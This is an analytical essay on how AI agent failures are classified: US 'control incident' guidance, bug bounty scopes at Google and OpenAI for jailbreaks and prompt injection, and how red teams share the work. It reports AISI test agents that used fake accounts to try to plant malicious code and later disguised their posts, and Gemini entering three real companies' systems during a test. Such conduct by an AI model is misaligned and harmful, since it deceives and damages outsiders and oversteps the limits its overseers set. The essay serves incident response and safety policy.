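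The agencies separate control incidents from attacks mainly by whether the agent's action was "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. If a stranger hides a command in an email and the agent obeys by forwarding a confidential file, the action counts as instructed and is not a control incident, even though the operator wanted the file to stay where it was. The agencies also treat an action as instructed if it results from a backdoor, a hidden trigger that somebody deliberately built into the model to change its behaviour.

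This exclusion fits the May categories, in which prompt injection was already an attack on AI. The two situations also require different investigations. After an injection, responders need to find the email, block its sender and check who else received it. If there was no injection, they need to examine the model, its training and the limits the operator set.

The test is harder to apply when the instruction comes from someone who is neither the operator nor an adversary. In Snyk's story about Indexer, the agent's actions were instructed if a saboteur wrote the misleading memo, but may count as uninstructed if a well-meaning colleague did.

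Including "implicit" limits could also make the category much broader. The owner of the inbox never told her agent to keep the contracts, but any reasonable person would have understood that she wanted them, so the deletion fits. A shop could claim an implicit rule that its chatbot refunds only lost parcels, and a refund based on a hallucination would then fit too. The false patient summary would not fit, because the model wrote the summary it was supposed to write but got it wrong.

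Such questions are less pressing for now because of who the guidance is for. The Vanguard USA quotes CISA as saying that it is intended for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. The practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents, but they were not written for uses such as a shop's refund chatbot. Green still expects the definitions to spread into contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits.

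### The UK institute's test runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a test of agents' hacking skills. In ten of the test's 122 runs, an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. It declared a security incident and contained it within about an hour of the discovery.

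Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that, of the seven models that took part, Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainer, created fake accounts to make its proposal look popular, and later edited its public posts to seem harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The institute knows of no harm from any of the 19 actions.

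According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, because it wanted to measure the most they could do. The agents therefore did not escape or break through a technical barrier when they used the internet.

Whether these were control incidents depends on the institute's implicit limits. The institute had asked the agents to solve a cybersecurity challenge, and a tester who removes the filters and gives agents internet access has arguably accepted some risk of attacks on outsiders. But accepting a risk is different from giving an instruction, and nobody had asked an agent to deceive a volunteer programmer. The actions were also outside the intended scope of the test, so they fit the definition well, and at least the attempt to plant malicious code was clearly significant.

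These events fit the May categories poorly. They were not AI-induced incidents under the working definition because no harm followed, and they were not AI cybersecurity incidents because no adversary had attacked the institute's models. The October definition adds a category that requires neither harm nor an attacker.

The definition also applies regardless of when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, which the institute has not been able to establish. Whether the agent had instructions or stayed within the operator's limits does not depend on its beliefs, though an agent that thinks it is in a simulation may seem less blameworthy.

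The numbers are harder to compare with those of other organisations. The institute declared one security incident for ten runs and 19 actions, but the October wording ("one or more" agents, "actions" in the plural) would allow a count of one, ten or 19. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, warns that one company may report a "safety anomaly" where another reports a cyber incident. It proposes a standard record of the agent's assignment, the action that went beyond it, the evidence and the effects on others. It also cautions against treating ten in 122 as the failure rate of products on sale, because those products keep their safeguards.

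### Gemini's entry into three companies

Google's case is less clear. In May 2026, Irregular, a company that tests AI models, ran a hacking exercise with Google's Gemini. The exercise involved a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, and somebody had left the internet connection open by mistake. A news round-up on Mondaq reports that Gemini got into one company's system by guessing a password and into two others with login details it found in a public repository, and that it stopped each time it recognised that it had reached a real company.

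Google confirmed the intrusions in September, after a newspaper reported them. Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said Gemini had believed the websites were part of the exercise. Google does not regard the episode as misalignment, as The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports.

This view is reasonable if Google's account is accurate. Google says Gemini was trying to do what the testers had asked, was wrong about where it was, and stopped when it found out. However, Google built the model and has an obvious interest in this conclusion.

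Whether a control incident occurred depends on the agent's instructions and limits. This is also a separate question from misalignment, which concerns what the model was trying to do. The testers set a limit when they chose a fictional target, and Gemini went beyond it. Their mistake with the internet connection does not rule out a control incident, because the agencies' own examples include an agent that exploits a weakness introduced by human error.

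"Uninstructed" is again hard to apply. The testers told Gemini to break into a company, so there was no control incident if the action was "entering the target's system", but they had not told it to enter "the system of a real business". The second description seems better, since limiting a task's scope is meant to control which systems the agent touches, and an agent that mistakes its target has left that scope whatever it believed. But the definition does not settle how narrowly to describe an action, so a company could choose the description that suits it.

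The definition also leaves unclear whose limits matter. It refers to the operator, but Google supplied the model and Irregular ran the exercise. If their rules had differed, Gemini could have broken one company's rules while following the other's.

Gemini's decision to stop does not turn the episode into a near-miss, because it had already entered the systems. Had it found the login details, checked who owned them and gone no further, "near-miss" would have been the right term. The distinction affects how serious the event looks more than whether others should hear of it. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked. The October guidance encourages developers to share near-misses with NIST and the NSA as well as incidents, so working safeguards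 are not in themselves a reason for silence. (Whether the law obliges a company to report an intrusion is a separate matter.)

For the three companies, this was clearly a cybersecurity incident under the statutory wording, because someone else's software entered their systems without permission. The purpose of Gemini's actions does not affect the classification.

### Victims and prompt-injected agents

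The co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticises the guidance from the victims' perspective in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. Between July and October 2026, four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or testing, and about half reached an outside party. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, but none of the victims was doing either at the time.

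This is true of the intended readers, but victims still have guidance. Under the October practices, developers should notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that were not its final target. Victims can also follow the ordinary rules for an intrusion, as the critic recommends.

The second objection is that the definition excludes agents that act on an injected prompt or have a backdoor. This may not matter much to a developer that tests unreleased models in a closed environment, since few outsiders can reach the agent. But if a company's agent reads customers' emails, an injected prompt is one of the most likely reasons for it to misbehave, and on the first day of an incident the company may be unable to tell whether the agent was following an injected prompt or acting on its own.

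Still, including agents hijacked by prompt injection would have made the new category less useful. Developers would have reported successful attacks and spontaneous misbehaviour under the same name, and nobody could have told from the totals whether agents were becoming harder to control. A better remedy would be to let responders record the cause as unknown and update it later.

### NIST's plan for two further parts

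In November 2026, NIST published Internal Report 8621, which summarises the May workshop and sets out NIST's plans, which include updating Special Publication 800-61, its general guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and a "possible Part B" on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. The plan also mentions separate voluntary principles for capable agents that go beyond their task during training and evaluation, which matches the document the three agencies published in October.

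Part B looks less certain than it did in May, when Raunak and Cihon listed recommendations on misuse and malfunction as one of two workstreams NIST would start with. The report gives no deadlines for either part.

Workshop participants had asked for consistent terms for classifying incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also pointed out that an AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. Part A would have to address this as much as Part B, because a prompt injection that worked once may fail when investigators try it again.

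If NIST finishes only Part A, a hospital could use it for a false patient summary caused by a hidden instruction, but not for one caused by the model's own error. The October guidance on agents does not cover the second case either.

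## Jailbreaks in the bug bounty programmes of Google and OpenAI

The US categories cover incidents and near-misses. Companies also have to classify the faults that outsiders find before anyone is harmed, and how they classify a fault determines whether the finder earns a bounty, or cash reward. Google calls its bug bounties vulnerability reward programmes (VRPs) and has run one since November 2010. In 2025 it paid over $17 million to more than 700 researchers across all its programmes, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

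### What a bounty pays for

A company that runs a bug bounty mainly wants to fix faults, so a good report shows engineers how to reproduce one fault and explains whom it could hurt. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes a rule under which OpenAI rewards "bug fixes" but not "requests for general product improvements". Bounties therefore tend to exclude faults that nobody can reproduce or repair, however harmful they are.

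The rules also have to give predictable answers. A stranger who may spend two weeks on a fault needs to know beforehand whether it counts, and reviewers need to treat the next stranger's report in the same way. Google pays only the first person to report a fault, so its reviewers must also decide whether two reports describe the same one. (They keep some freedom. Google's rules leave every payment to its discretion.)

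When rules are unclear, reviewers spend time on reports that people submit in the hope that they qualify, and AI has made reports easier to write. Google now receives 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023, and the average report is three times as long, according to Google's *Expanding Transparency*. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) describes how invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed the programme's reviewers. Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through that programme.

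Those reports were about ordinary software, where a reviewer can run the code to check whether the fault exists. A report that a chatbot wrote something objectionable takes a minute to produce and can be much harder to judge.

### Google's criteria of October 2023

On 26 October 2023, Google (2023) published its first detailed criteria for bugs in generative AI products. Google and other companies had made voluntary commitments on AI at the White House that July. Google placed the criteria in its programme for abuse, not the one for ordinary security flaws.

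Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define a security vulnerability as a loophole that needs a fix, whereas an abuse risk often comes with a feature that Google wants to keep, such as reviews on Google Maps. A technique for posting large numbers of fake reviews without detection qualifies for a reward, but a report that one restaurant has fake reviews does not. By March 2025, rewards ranged from $100 to $13,337, depending on how likely the abuse was and how much harm it could do.

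Google was therefore already paying for problems that it did not consider security vulnerabilities. It could have paid for jailbreaks on the same basis, but it left them out. The table shows the main pairs in the 2023 criteria.

| Type of problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attacks | Injections that victims cannot see and that change their accounts or assets; injections into tools whose answers decide something that directly affects them | Jailbreaks, hallucinations and other false or forbidden content in the finder's own session |
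| Extraction of training data | Sensitive, non-public information | Public or harmless information |
| Inputs that make a model err | Reliable errors in a security control that an adversary can exploit | Errors with no convincing attack or feasible path to harm |
| Model theft | The exact architecture or weights of a confidential model | An imprecise copy, or a model that is not confidential |

Most of the problems in the middle column expose somebody's secret or harm someone other than the finder. Google also excluded harmful uses of AI that other tools already allow, such as getting an answer to a dangerous question when that answer is already online.

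Suppose a hospital uses a Google product to summarise patients' records. If a stranger's hidden instruction makes the summary omit a penicillin allergy, someone who reports the flaw has a good claim to a bounty, because a doctor will use the summary to decide on treatment. If the model omits the allergy on its own, the error counts as a hallucination under the criteria, and reporting it earns no bounty.

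Google still considered the excluded problems a concern. *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* (Richardson and Hansen, 2023), published the same day, named unfair bias and hallucinations among the new concerns that generative AI raises, and described testing for such risks as the work of Google's trust and safety teams. The post also listed "the production of harmful content", alongside model tampering and data poisoning, as a threat to the machine learning supply chain. The bounty's scope was thus narrower than Google's idea of what AI security should protect against.

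### Why Google left jailbreaks out

In its first year the extended programme received over 140 reports on generative AI products and paid more than $50,000. About one report in six led a product team to make a change, a rate similar to that of Google's other bounties. Many researchers were working on jailbreaks and kept asking Google to pay for them. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives three reasons for excluding them, some better than others.

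One reason is that a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so its impact on users is hard to assess. This reasoning suits a case where a user tricks a chatbot into swearing at him, but it is poorly suited to instructions for making a weapon. Google's criteria are based on harm to its users, and the people endangered by such instructions are outside the session and may never have used a Google product.

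Duplicates are a more serious problem. Suppose two people get the same forbidden answer with differently worded prompts based on a similar idea. With an ordinary bug, reviewers can usually tell from the repair whether both people found the same thing, because one patch either closes both routes or leaves one open. A jailbreak often has no such patch, so reviewers have nothing to compare the reports against. They can either pay both people, which would encourage others to submit more rewordings, or pay only one and explain why.

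Google also suspects that any model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, and that fully preventing them may be infeasible. If so, a company that pays for individual jailbreaks could keep paying indefinitely. This is a sound objection to offering to pay for every jailbreak, but a company can limit what it pays for. Google does this with Maps, where it pays for the technique rather than for each fake review.

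Reports can also be hard to reproduce, for prompt injection as much as for jailbreaks. Closely related models can respond differently to the same input, and a fault may disappear and return as Google changes a model's training. Even with the same model and settings, an input may work only once in a hundred tries. A reviewer who tried such an input 50 times would have about a 60% chance of never seeing it work (0.99^50 ≈ 0.6), and could not then tell the rare fault from a mistaken report.

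Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks and other problems excluded from its bug bounty programme, partly to develop ways of judging their impact and recognising duplicates. Because a grant pays for the research rather than for each finding, Google could learn about jailbreaks without first deciding how much to pay for one.

### Google's AI programme of October 2025

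Google replaced the 2023 arrangement with a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program on 6 October 2025. By then, Google had paid over $430,000 in rewards for AI-related issues. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that two of the company's security engineering managers, Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett, admitted that the scope of the rewards "wasn't always clear".

Google now counts an issue as AI-related if interaction with a language model or another generative system is an integral part of it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. The theft of a password to an AI product would presumably not count.

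Google pays for attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without the user's approval, or steal a model's parameters. The scope also covers lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment, unauthorised use of server features, persistent denial of service and some forms of phishing on Google's own sites. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* gives the highest rewards:

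- Changing a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product, such as Search, the Gemini apps or Gmail, and up to $15,000 in a standard one, such as AI Studio.
- Leaking sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either tier.

Bonuses for novelty and for the quality of the report can raise a payment to $30,000.

Google's programme still excludes jailbreaks and alignment issues. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine add prompt injections to the exclusions without qualification, which is misleading because the exclusion applies to direct injection, where users change the output a model gives them. When an injection causes an unauthorised action or a leak, Google pays for that result. Its examples of qualifying bugs, as reported in OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, include an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and another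 that summarises somebody's email and sends the summary to the attacker.

The 2025 rules are clearer about leaks than the 2023 rules. The 2023 entries on prompt injection covered changes to a victim's account and decisions that affected the victim. An injection that only copied private email therefore had to fit under the entry on decisions or under a general clause for other valid bugs.

Google also now uses one reward table for abuse and security issues. A single panel pays the highest amount that either classification would allow, so a finder no longer loses money when a reviewer calls an attack abuse instead of a security flaw. However, a finder can still earn $20,000 for an attack with a victim but nothing for a problem with content.

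Google asks people to report content problems through the feedback function in each product. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) gives two reasons. First, the function records details that the safety teams need for a diagnosis, such as the model version and the user's context. Second, content problems need a different kind of fix, which is long-term safety training across a whole model. SecurityWeek quotes Google's related point that a bounty should give finders timely rewards. That is hard to do if the company must first collect many reports and retrain a model.

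The point about context is practical but not decisive, because Google could build a bounty form that collects the same details. In 2024 it was already planning to look for safe ways to gather the information it needed to reproduce AI bugs. The argument about how these problems are fixed is stronger. If one bad answer is useful mainly as part of a pattern, it makes little sense to pay a large sum for the first example and nothing for the next 500, from which the safety team may learn more.

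Finders who report a problem through the feedback function earn nothing for work that may have taken weeks. The separation also produces odd results with agents. If a stranger's email tricks a Google assistant into deleting a year of its owner's emails, the report falls into the category with the highest reward. Infosecurity Magazine reports that one qualifying group in this category is called "rogue actions". If the assistant deletes the same emails because it misunderstood a request to tidy up, that is an alignment issue, which Google sends to the feedback function.

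heise online's *Google* puts the company's total rewards for AI vulnerabilities in 2025 at $890,000, only about 5% of the year's rewards. An invitation-only event in Tokyo that April, Google's first dedicated to hacking AI, produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. Google therefore paid selected researchers several times as much in a few days as it had paid for open submissions in their whole first year. The figures don't show how much of the difference came from better researchers and how much from higher rewards.

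### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

OpenAI (2026) opened a second public bounty, the Safety Bug Bounty, on 25 March, alongside its existing security bounty. The new programme accepts reports of abuse and safety risks "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". Google had merged abuse and security into one table five months earlier. OpenAI kept two programmes but lets its reviewers move reports between them, so someone who submits to the wrong one should not lose the reward.

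The new programme has three categories. The largest concerns agents, including those that connect to other software through the Model Context Protocol. It covers third-party text that hijacks a victim's agent, agents that do forbidden things on OpenAI's website at scale, and other harmful actions by agents if the harm is plausible and material. Another covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, such as output that reveals details of a model's reasoning. The last covers ways around OpenAI's account controls, such as evading a ban or defeating the checks against automation.

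OpenAI treats prompt injection as a safety problem, although NIST, OWASP and the Coalition for Secure AI all treat it as a security matter. The reason may be another OpenAI rule, under which the security programme handles any flaw that gives users access beyond their permissions. A hijacked agent need not exceed its permissions. For example, if its owner has allowed it to read her email and send messages, an attacker can make it use that access against her. On this reading, OpenAI uses "security" only for broken access controls and "safety" for the misuse of properly granted access.

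A hijacking must work at least 50% of the time. This threshold addresses Google's problem with rare faults, because reviewers can stop testing after a reasonable number of failures. But the announcement does not set the number of attempts, and small samples are unreliable. In a test of ten attempts, an attack with a true success rate of 40% would meet the threshold more than a third of the time, and one with a true rate of 50% would miss it almost two fifths of the time.

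The 50% threshold also reflects convenience for reviewers more than the danger of an attack. An attacker who sends a malicious email to 100,000 people needs only a 5% success rate to hijack 5,000 agents. OpenAI would be right to worry about that attack, but under the 50% rule it would not have to pay for the report. A lower threshold with a fixed number of trials would catch more of these cases but take more of the reviewers' time.

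The top reward of $7,500 requires a report of a severe, consistently reproducible problem with clear steps for dealing with it, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The requirement for clear steps is much harder to meet for a jailbreak than for an agent that sends a file without asking first, because "train the model to refuse more reliably" sounds like the general product improvement that OpenAI won't pay for.

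OpenAI says that jailbreaks are out of scope, and gives rude language and information that is easy to find with a search engine as examples of results that do not qualify. The announcement also excludes content-policy bypasses "without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", which might suggest that a bypass with such an impact could qualify. A separate clause allows case-by-case rewards for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

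Suppose somebody finds a jailbreak that reliably produces working malware. The finder could easily demonstrate its impact, but the blanket exclusion of jailbreaks seems to apply, and the finder would still need to propose a discrete fix. A reviewer could reject the report under the rules. It is uncertain whether a reviewer could also accept it, and the finder would not know before doing the work.

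Agents that misbehave without an attacker are in a similar position. The category for other harmful actions doesn't mention an attacker, so it appears to cover the agent that emptied its owner's inbox. But ITPro reports a general condition that an attacker must be able to abuse the issue to cause material harm. The finder would probably have to show that an outsider could provoke the deletion, which would make the report about an attack.

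### The bounty for biology jailbreaks

OpenAI pays far more for one kind of jailbreak than for anything in its public safety programme. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary bounty on GPT-5.5 into a continuing private one, the OpenAI Bio Bounty Program, and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. A universal jailbreak gets around a model's refusals across many requests. To earn the full reward, it must defeat a biosafety challenge that OpenAI has set in advance. OpenAI may pay smaller amounts for partial success.

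OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from the programme after 27 July, leaving only GPT-5.6 in scope. It described the programme as covering its frontier models from GPT-5.6 onwards and promised to tell participants about later changes. Applications are open continuously, but people must be accepted before they can claim a reward for a jailbreak. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, must already have a ChatGPT account, and sign a non-disclosure agreement if OpenAI accepts them.

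These conditions address most of Google's objections to paying for jailbreaks. The challenge defines success, so reviewers do not have to estimate the harm from each answer. Because the jailbreak must be universal, a participant cannot collect $50,000 for every new wording that produces one forbidden sentence. Selecting the participants limits the number of reports. Duplicates could still cause disputes if two people defeat the challenge by similar means.

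OpenAI has not solved the problem of how to fix jailbreaks, though. Defeating the challenge proves that the safeguards failed, but it doesn't guarantee that engineers can repair them with one change. The company seems to be paying for a measurement of how well its protection against biological misuse holds up, rather than for a bug fix. That measurement is valuable even when a fix is slow, because OpenAI can use it to decide whether to add other controls.

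Separating security from safety by remedy therefore explains the two public programmes much better than it explains this one, which is an exception because of the severity of the possible harm. A company can tolerate many successful attempts to make a chatbot swear, but it may be unable to tolerate even one reliable way to get help with a biological weapon.

### Three reports compared

Three imaginary reports show how much the results can differ. In the first, a user gets a chatbot to be rude. In the second, a stranger's email contains an instruction that makes the recipient's AI assistant send the recipient's private messages to the stranger. The third describes a universal jailbreak for biological questions. The results in the table apply if each report is new and its finder followed the rules.

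| Report | Google's AI programme | OpenAI's safety programme | OpenAI's biology programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude output | No reward, use product feedback | No reward | Not relevant |
| Injected email that leaks data | Up to $15,000 for the leak, before bonuses | Up to $7,500 if it works at least half the time | Not relevant |
| Universal biology jailbreak | No reward, use product feedback | No reward | Up to $50,000 for an accepted participant |

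The rude output would not qualify for a bounty even if the finder could reproduce it every time, because it harmed nobody else and neither company pays for changes to a model's tone. The slur that the retailer's chatbot used in reply to a complaint about a parcel would not qualify either, although that customer had not provoked it and was in some sense a victim. Google would class it as a content problem, and OpenAI would ask for demonstrable harm and a discrete fix.

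The injected email is the easiest case to justify paying for, because it involves an attacker, a victim and a loss of confidential data. Engineers can also interrupt the attack at several points, for instance by making the assistant ask before it sends anything to a new address. Google's panel might pay more than $15,000 if the attack also changed the victim's account. OpenAI's reviewers could pass the report to the security team if they found that the assistant had exceeded its permissions.

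The same biology jailbreak can earn $50,000 or nothing, depending on where the finder submits it and whether OpenAI has accepted her. Classifying findings by cause does not explain the difference in rewards, because all three finders acted against the model's limits or showed how an attacker could. Classifying them by what is harmed would make the email a security matter and the dangerous instructions a safety matter, yet the dangerous instructions earn the largest reward. A researcher can therefore predict payment better from a programme's list of exclusions than from whether her finding counts as security.

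### Disclosure of flaws that no bounty covers

A company can accept a report without paying for it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) builds on this distinction. It calls on providers of general-purpose AI systems to run disclosure programmes that let outsiders report many kinds of flaws, not only security vulnerabilities. These would include jailbreaks and could include the false patient summary.

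The proposal has three parts. Researchers would use a standard form for AI flaws and follow agreed rules of engagement, which should make reports easier to reproduce and sort. Providers would open broad disclosure programmes and give researchers a legal safe harbour, a commitment not to take action against people who test a system in good faith and within the rules. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw affects, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on another's.

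The safe harbour matters because testing a safeguard often means asking for what the provider forbids. A researcher who tries to get weapons instructions from a chatbot can look like someone who wants the weapon, and the provider may close her account or threaten to sue. Existing programmes give uneven protection. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI has exceptions for purposes including educational and scientific work, and Google says these allow academics, journalists and security researchers to report problems through the feedback buttons. OpenAI admits only selected people to its biology programme.

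The most obvious objection is the number of reports. Google froze part of a bounty because its reviewers could not cope with invalid reports about software, and a programme open to every false, biased or offensive answer could attract many more. Removing the reward would discourage people who submit reports only for money, but reviewers would still have to read the rest. A standard form helps little if a language model can fill it in convincingly.

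Providers can also object that a long list of flaws is not a plan for repairing them. Kotsovinos and Flynn's argument about model-wide training applies here, since a safety team may learn more from thousands of ordinary feedback reports than from 50 carefully documented ones. This objection is weaker than it seems, because a company has reason to want both kinds of report. Ordinary feedback shows what users often encounter, while a skilled researcher can find a rare failure that no user has met yet.

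The objection about dangerous information is harder to answer. Once engineers have patched a flaw in ordinary software, publishing it usually does limited damage to users who have installed the patch. A jailbreak may have no complete patch, so the usual waiting period before publication might never end. If the jailbreak also works on other companies' models, sharing it widely warns their engineers but increases the chance that it reaches someone who will use it. Longpre and colleagues' shared infrastructure would therefore need rules on who may see a report, and strict ones for biology.

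A safe harbour could also protect dishonest people, since somebody caught extracting dangerous instructions could claim to have been doing research. Rules of engagement reduce this risk if they require testers to report promptly and forbid them to use what they obtain, because a person who kept the instructions and told nobody would have broken the rules. Companies would still have to distinguish honest researchers from dishonest users while the testing was under way, and might restrict an account before they knew which kind of person held it.

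The case for broader disclosure is strongest for serious flaws that the bounties exclude or keep private. Google tells researchers that it buys "bugs, not silence". Reports submitted to its general programme from 1 December 2026 that earn $10,000 or more will normally become public after the flaw is fixed. Jailbreaks sent through product feedback have no equivalent public record. OpenAI's biology programme may pay well for a jailbreak that also works on Google's Gemini, but the researcher who found it has signed a non-disclosure agreement and, depending on the terms, may not be free to warn Google.

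## Which team owns an AI failure

OpenAI's reviewers can move a bounty report between the safety and security programmes because the finder has already explained what went wrong. When a failure first appears as a customer's complaint or an odd figure in the accounts, the company has to decide who investigates it without such an explanation.

### What the three teams do

A security team watches for people who try to get into a company's systems or misuse the access they have. It works with logs, alerts and access controls, and can often stop an attack within minutes by revoking a password or disconnecting a server. It usually has less say over whether a product should go on sale.

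A trust and safety team monitors how people use the product. Google's job advertisement for a *Senior Analyst, Content Adversarial Red Team* describes the work as protecting users from abuse and fraud across products such as Search, Maps and Gmail. These teams typically write content rules, read user reports, adjust filters and close accounts. Closing an account stops one abusive customer, but it doesn't fix a chatbot that insults customers without provocation.

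Responsible AI teams have most of their influence before release. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the company reviewed more than 450 "sensitive uses" between July 2025 and June 2026. These are uses that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious injury or restrict human rights. Microsoft's rules for deploying other companies' AI applications also prohibit some uses.

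Someone outside these teams may make the final decision. At Google, executives with expertise in responsible AI review the test results and decide whether to launch, according to the company's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025). Testers may also arrive too late to challenge or change much. *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red teaming for generative AI, describes red teaming as "the last pass", done when developers have largely finished and changes are expensive.

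### Microsoft's combined red team

Microsoft's AI red team wrote the taxonomy that labels agent failures as safety or security, and it tests for both. Microsoft (2025) calls the team one of the first in the industry to do so. The company set it up in 2018 to look for conventional security flaws and for inputs that fool older machine learning models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products.

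The team worked mainly on application security in 2021. Since then, it has increasingly looked for responsible AI harms, such as hate speech or content that encourages self-harm, and has encountered them more often as companies put models into more applications. This change in its workload doesn't show how often products have either kind of failure.

For each test, the team records whom it is imitating, such as a scammer or an ordinary user. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when someone extracts it with a jailbreak. Two of their five case studies involve no attacker. In one of these, testers wrote to a chatbot as people in distress, including some who spoke of harming themselves.

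The other concerned gender bias in an image generator. Testers asked for pictures of, for example, a secretary and a boss without specifying gender, ran each prompt 50 times, and labelled the results by hand. The team also found a flaw in a video-processing application, which used an outdated version of a common component. A specially made video file could have let an attacker reach the company's internal systems, so the engineers updated the component and isolated it. No comparable update makes an image generator fair, and people would first have to agree on what a fair set of pictures looks like.

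Bullwinkel and colleagues give three reasons why harmful content is harder to assess than a security flaw. Testers who find a prompt that produces harmful content may not know how likely the prompt is to work again. They have little insight into why it worked or what other prompts would do the same. They also need a detailed policy to decide whether the content counts as harmful.

The work therefore needs skills that few security teams have. The team can use a language model to spot hate speech or sexual content, but models are unreliable for assessing content about medicine or weapons, so the team has turned to specialists for content it could not judge itself. It is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to write guidelines on distressed users. It also needs people who know other languages and cultures.

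One team can test for every kind of failure while other teams fix them. Microsoft's red team, for example, only identifies risks, and the product teams have to reduce them.

Microsoft has also combined the reports it receives. Its Security Response Center handled over 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Conventional security impacts, such as disclosed information or unauthorised privileges, together account for about 44% of the cases, and "AI-derived harm" accounts for 13%. The figures probably understate the harms ordinary users experience, because people send these reports to a security centre.

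Microsoft rejected 28% of the cases as "not a vulnerability" and another 7.4% as "not a safety harm", so in over a third of cases reviewers had to establish that a report was neither. (They could not reproduce a further 4.5%.) If security and safety had separate intakes, some of those reports would presumably have gone back and forth between them.

Once a case is open, the response centre, the product groups and the lawyers follow shared playbooks on 13 topics. The red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, 1.5 times as many as in 2024.

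The teams can also work together before release. The red team and the sensitive-uses reviewers examined Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars. They listed jailbreaks, prompt injection, harmful content and inaccuracy among its main risks. One resulting safeguard requires the agent to get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's instructions already gave that approval.

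### Google's separate teams

Google divides the testing of its AI. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) describes one part, an AI Red Team that imitates attackers ranging from foreign states to malicious insiders. The team starts each exercise by defining who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want, so the procedure doesn't cover an ordinary customer who gets a wrong answer.

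A different group, the Content Adversarial Red Team, belongs to Trust and Safety. It completed over 350 exercises in 2025 on text, images, audio, video and agents, according to The AI Track's *Google Publishes 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*.

This arrangement lets each team specialise. Fabian and Rosenblatt say that most AI security problems appear only once a model is part of a product and can act or read sensitive information, so the security testers can concentrate on access. These testers still use what the content testers learn, and they join Google's conventional red team for attacks that first require getting into internal systems.

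Failures are harder to assign to a team when an agent causes harm without an attacker. Fabian (2026) says in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* that the red team's core mission is still to prepare for real-world attackers, who now use agents. When an agent deletes its owner's email by mistake, there is no attacker, and the damage isn't in the content. The content team may catch such a failure in its exercises on agents, but an employee couldn't tell from either team's name where to report it.

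Researchers disagree on which model is better. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) treats AI red teaming as a specialised form of cyber red teaming, and recommends that testers and the companies they test agree beforehand on who handles the disclosure of flaws. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) objects to treating the work as purely adversarial. It proposes that mixed teams ask both whether a system works for people's interests and whether it could work against them. The second question covers attacks, and asking the first would also catch problems like the slur in the parcel chat.

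### Surveys of who is responsible

ISACA, a professional body for people who audit and govern information technology, asked about responsibility in its 2026 AI Pulse Poll. The sample, described in ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), came from IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology. In ISACA's paraphrase, the question was who is ultimately responsible if an AI system causes harm or serious error in the respondent's organisation. ISACA reports these answers:

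- The board or executives: 28%
- The chief information officer or chief technology officer: 18%
- The chief information security officer (CISO): 13%
- Don't know: 20%

In ISACA's survey, more respondents did not know who was ultimately responsible than named the CISO, although people who work in audit and security should know better than most. The phrase "ultimately responsible" also concerns blame, and a board member can be answerable for a wrong refund without being the person who receives the alert. Only 43% of respondents were completely or fairly confident that their organisation could investigate an AI incident.

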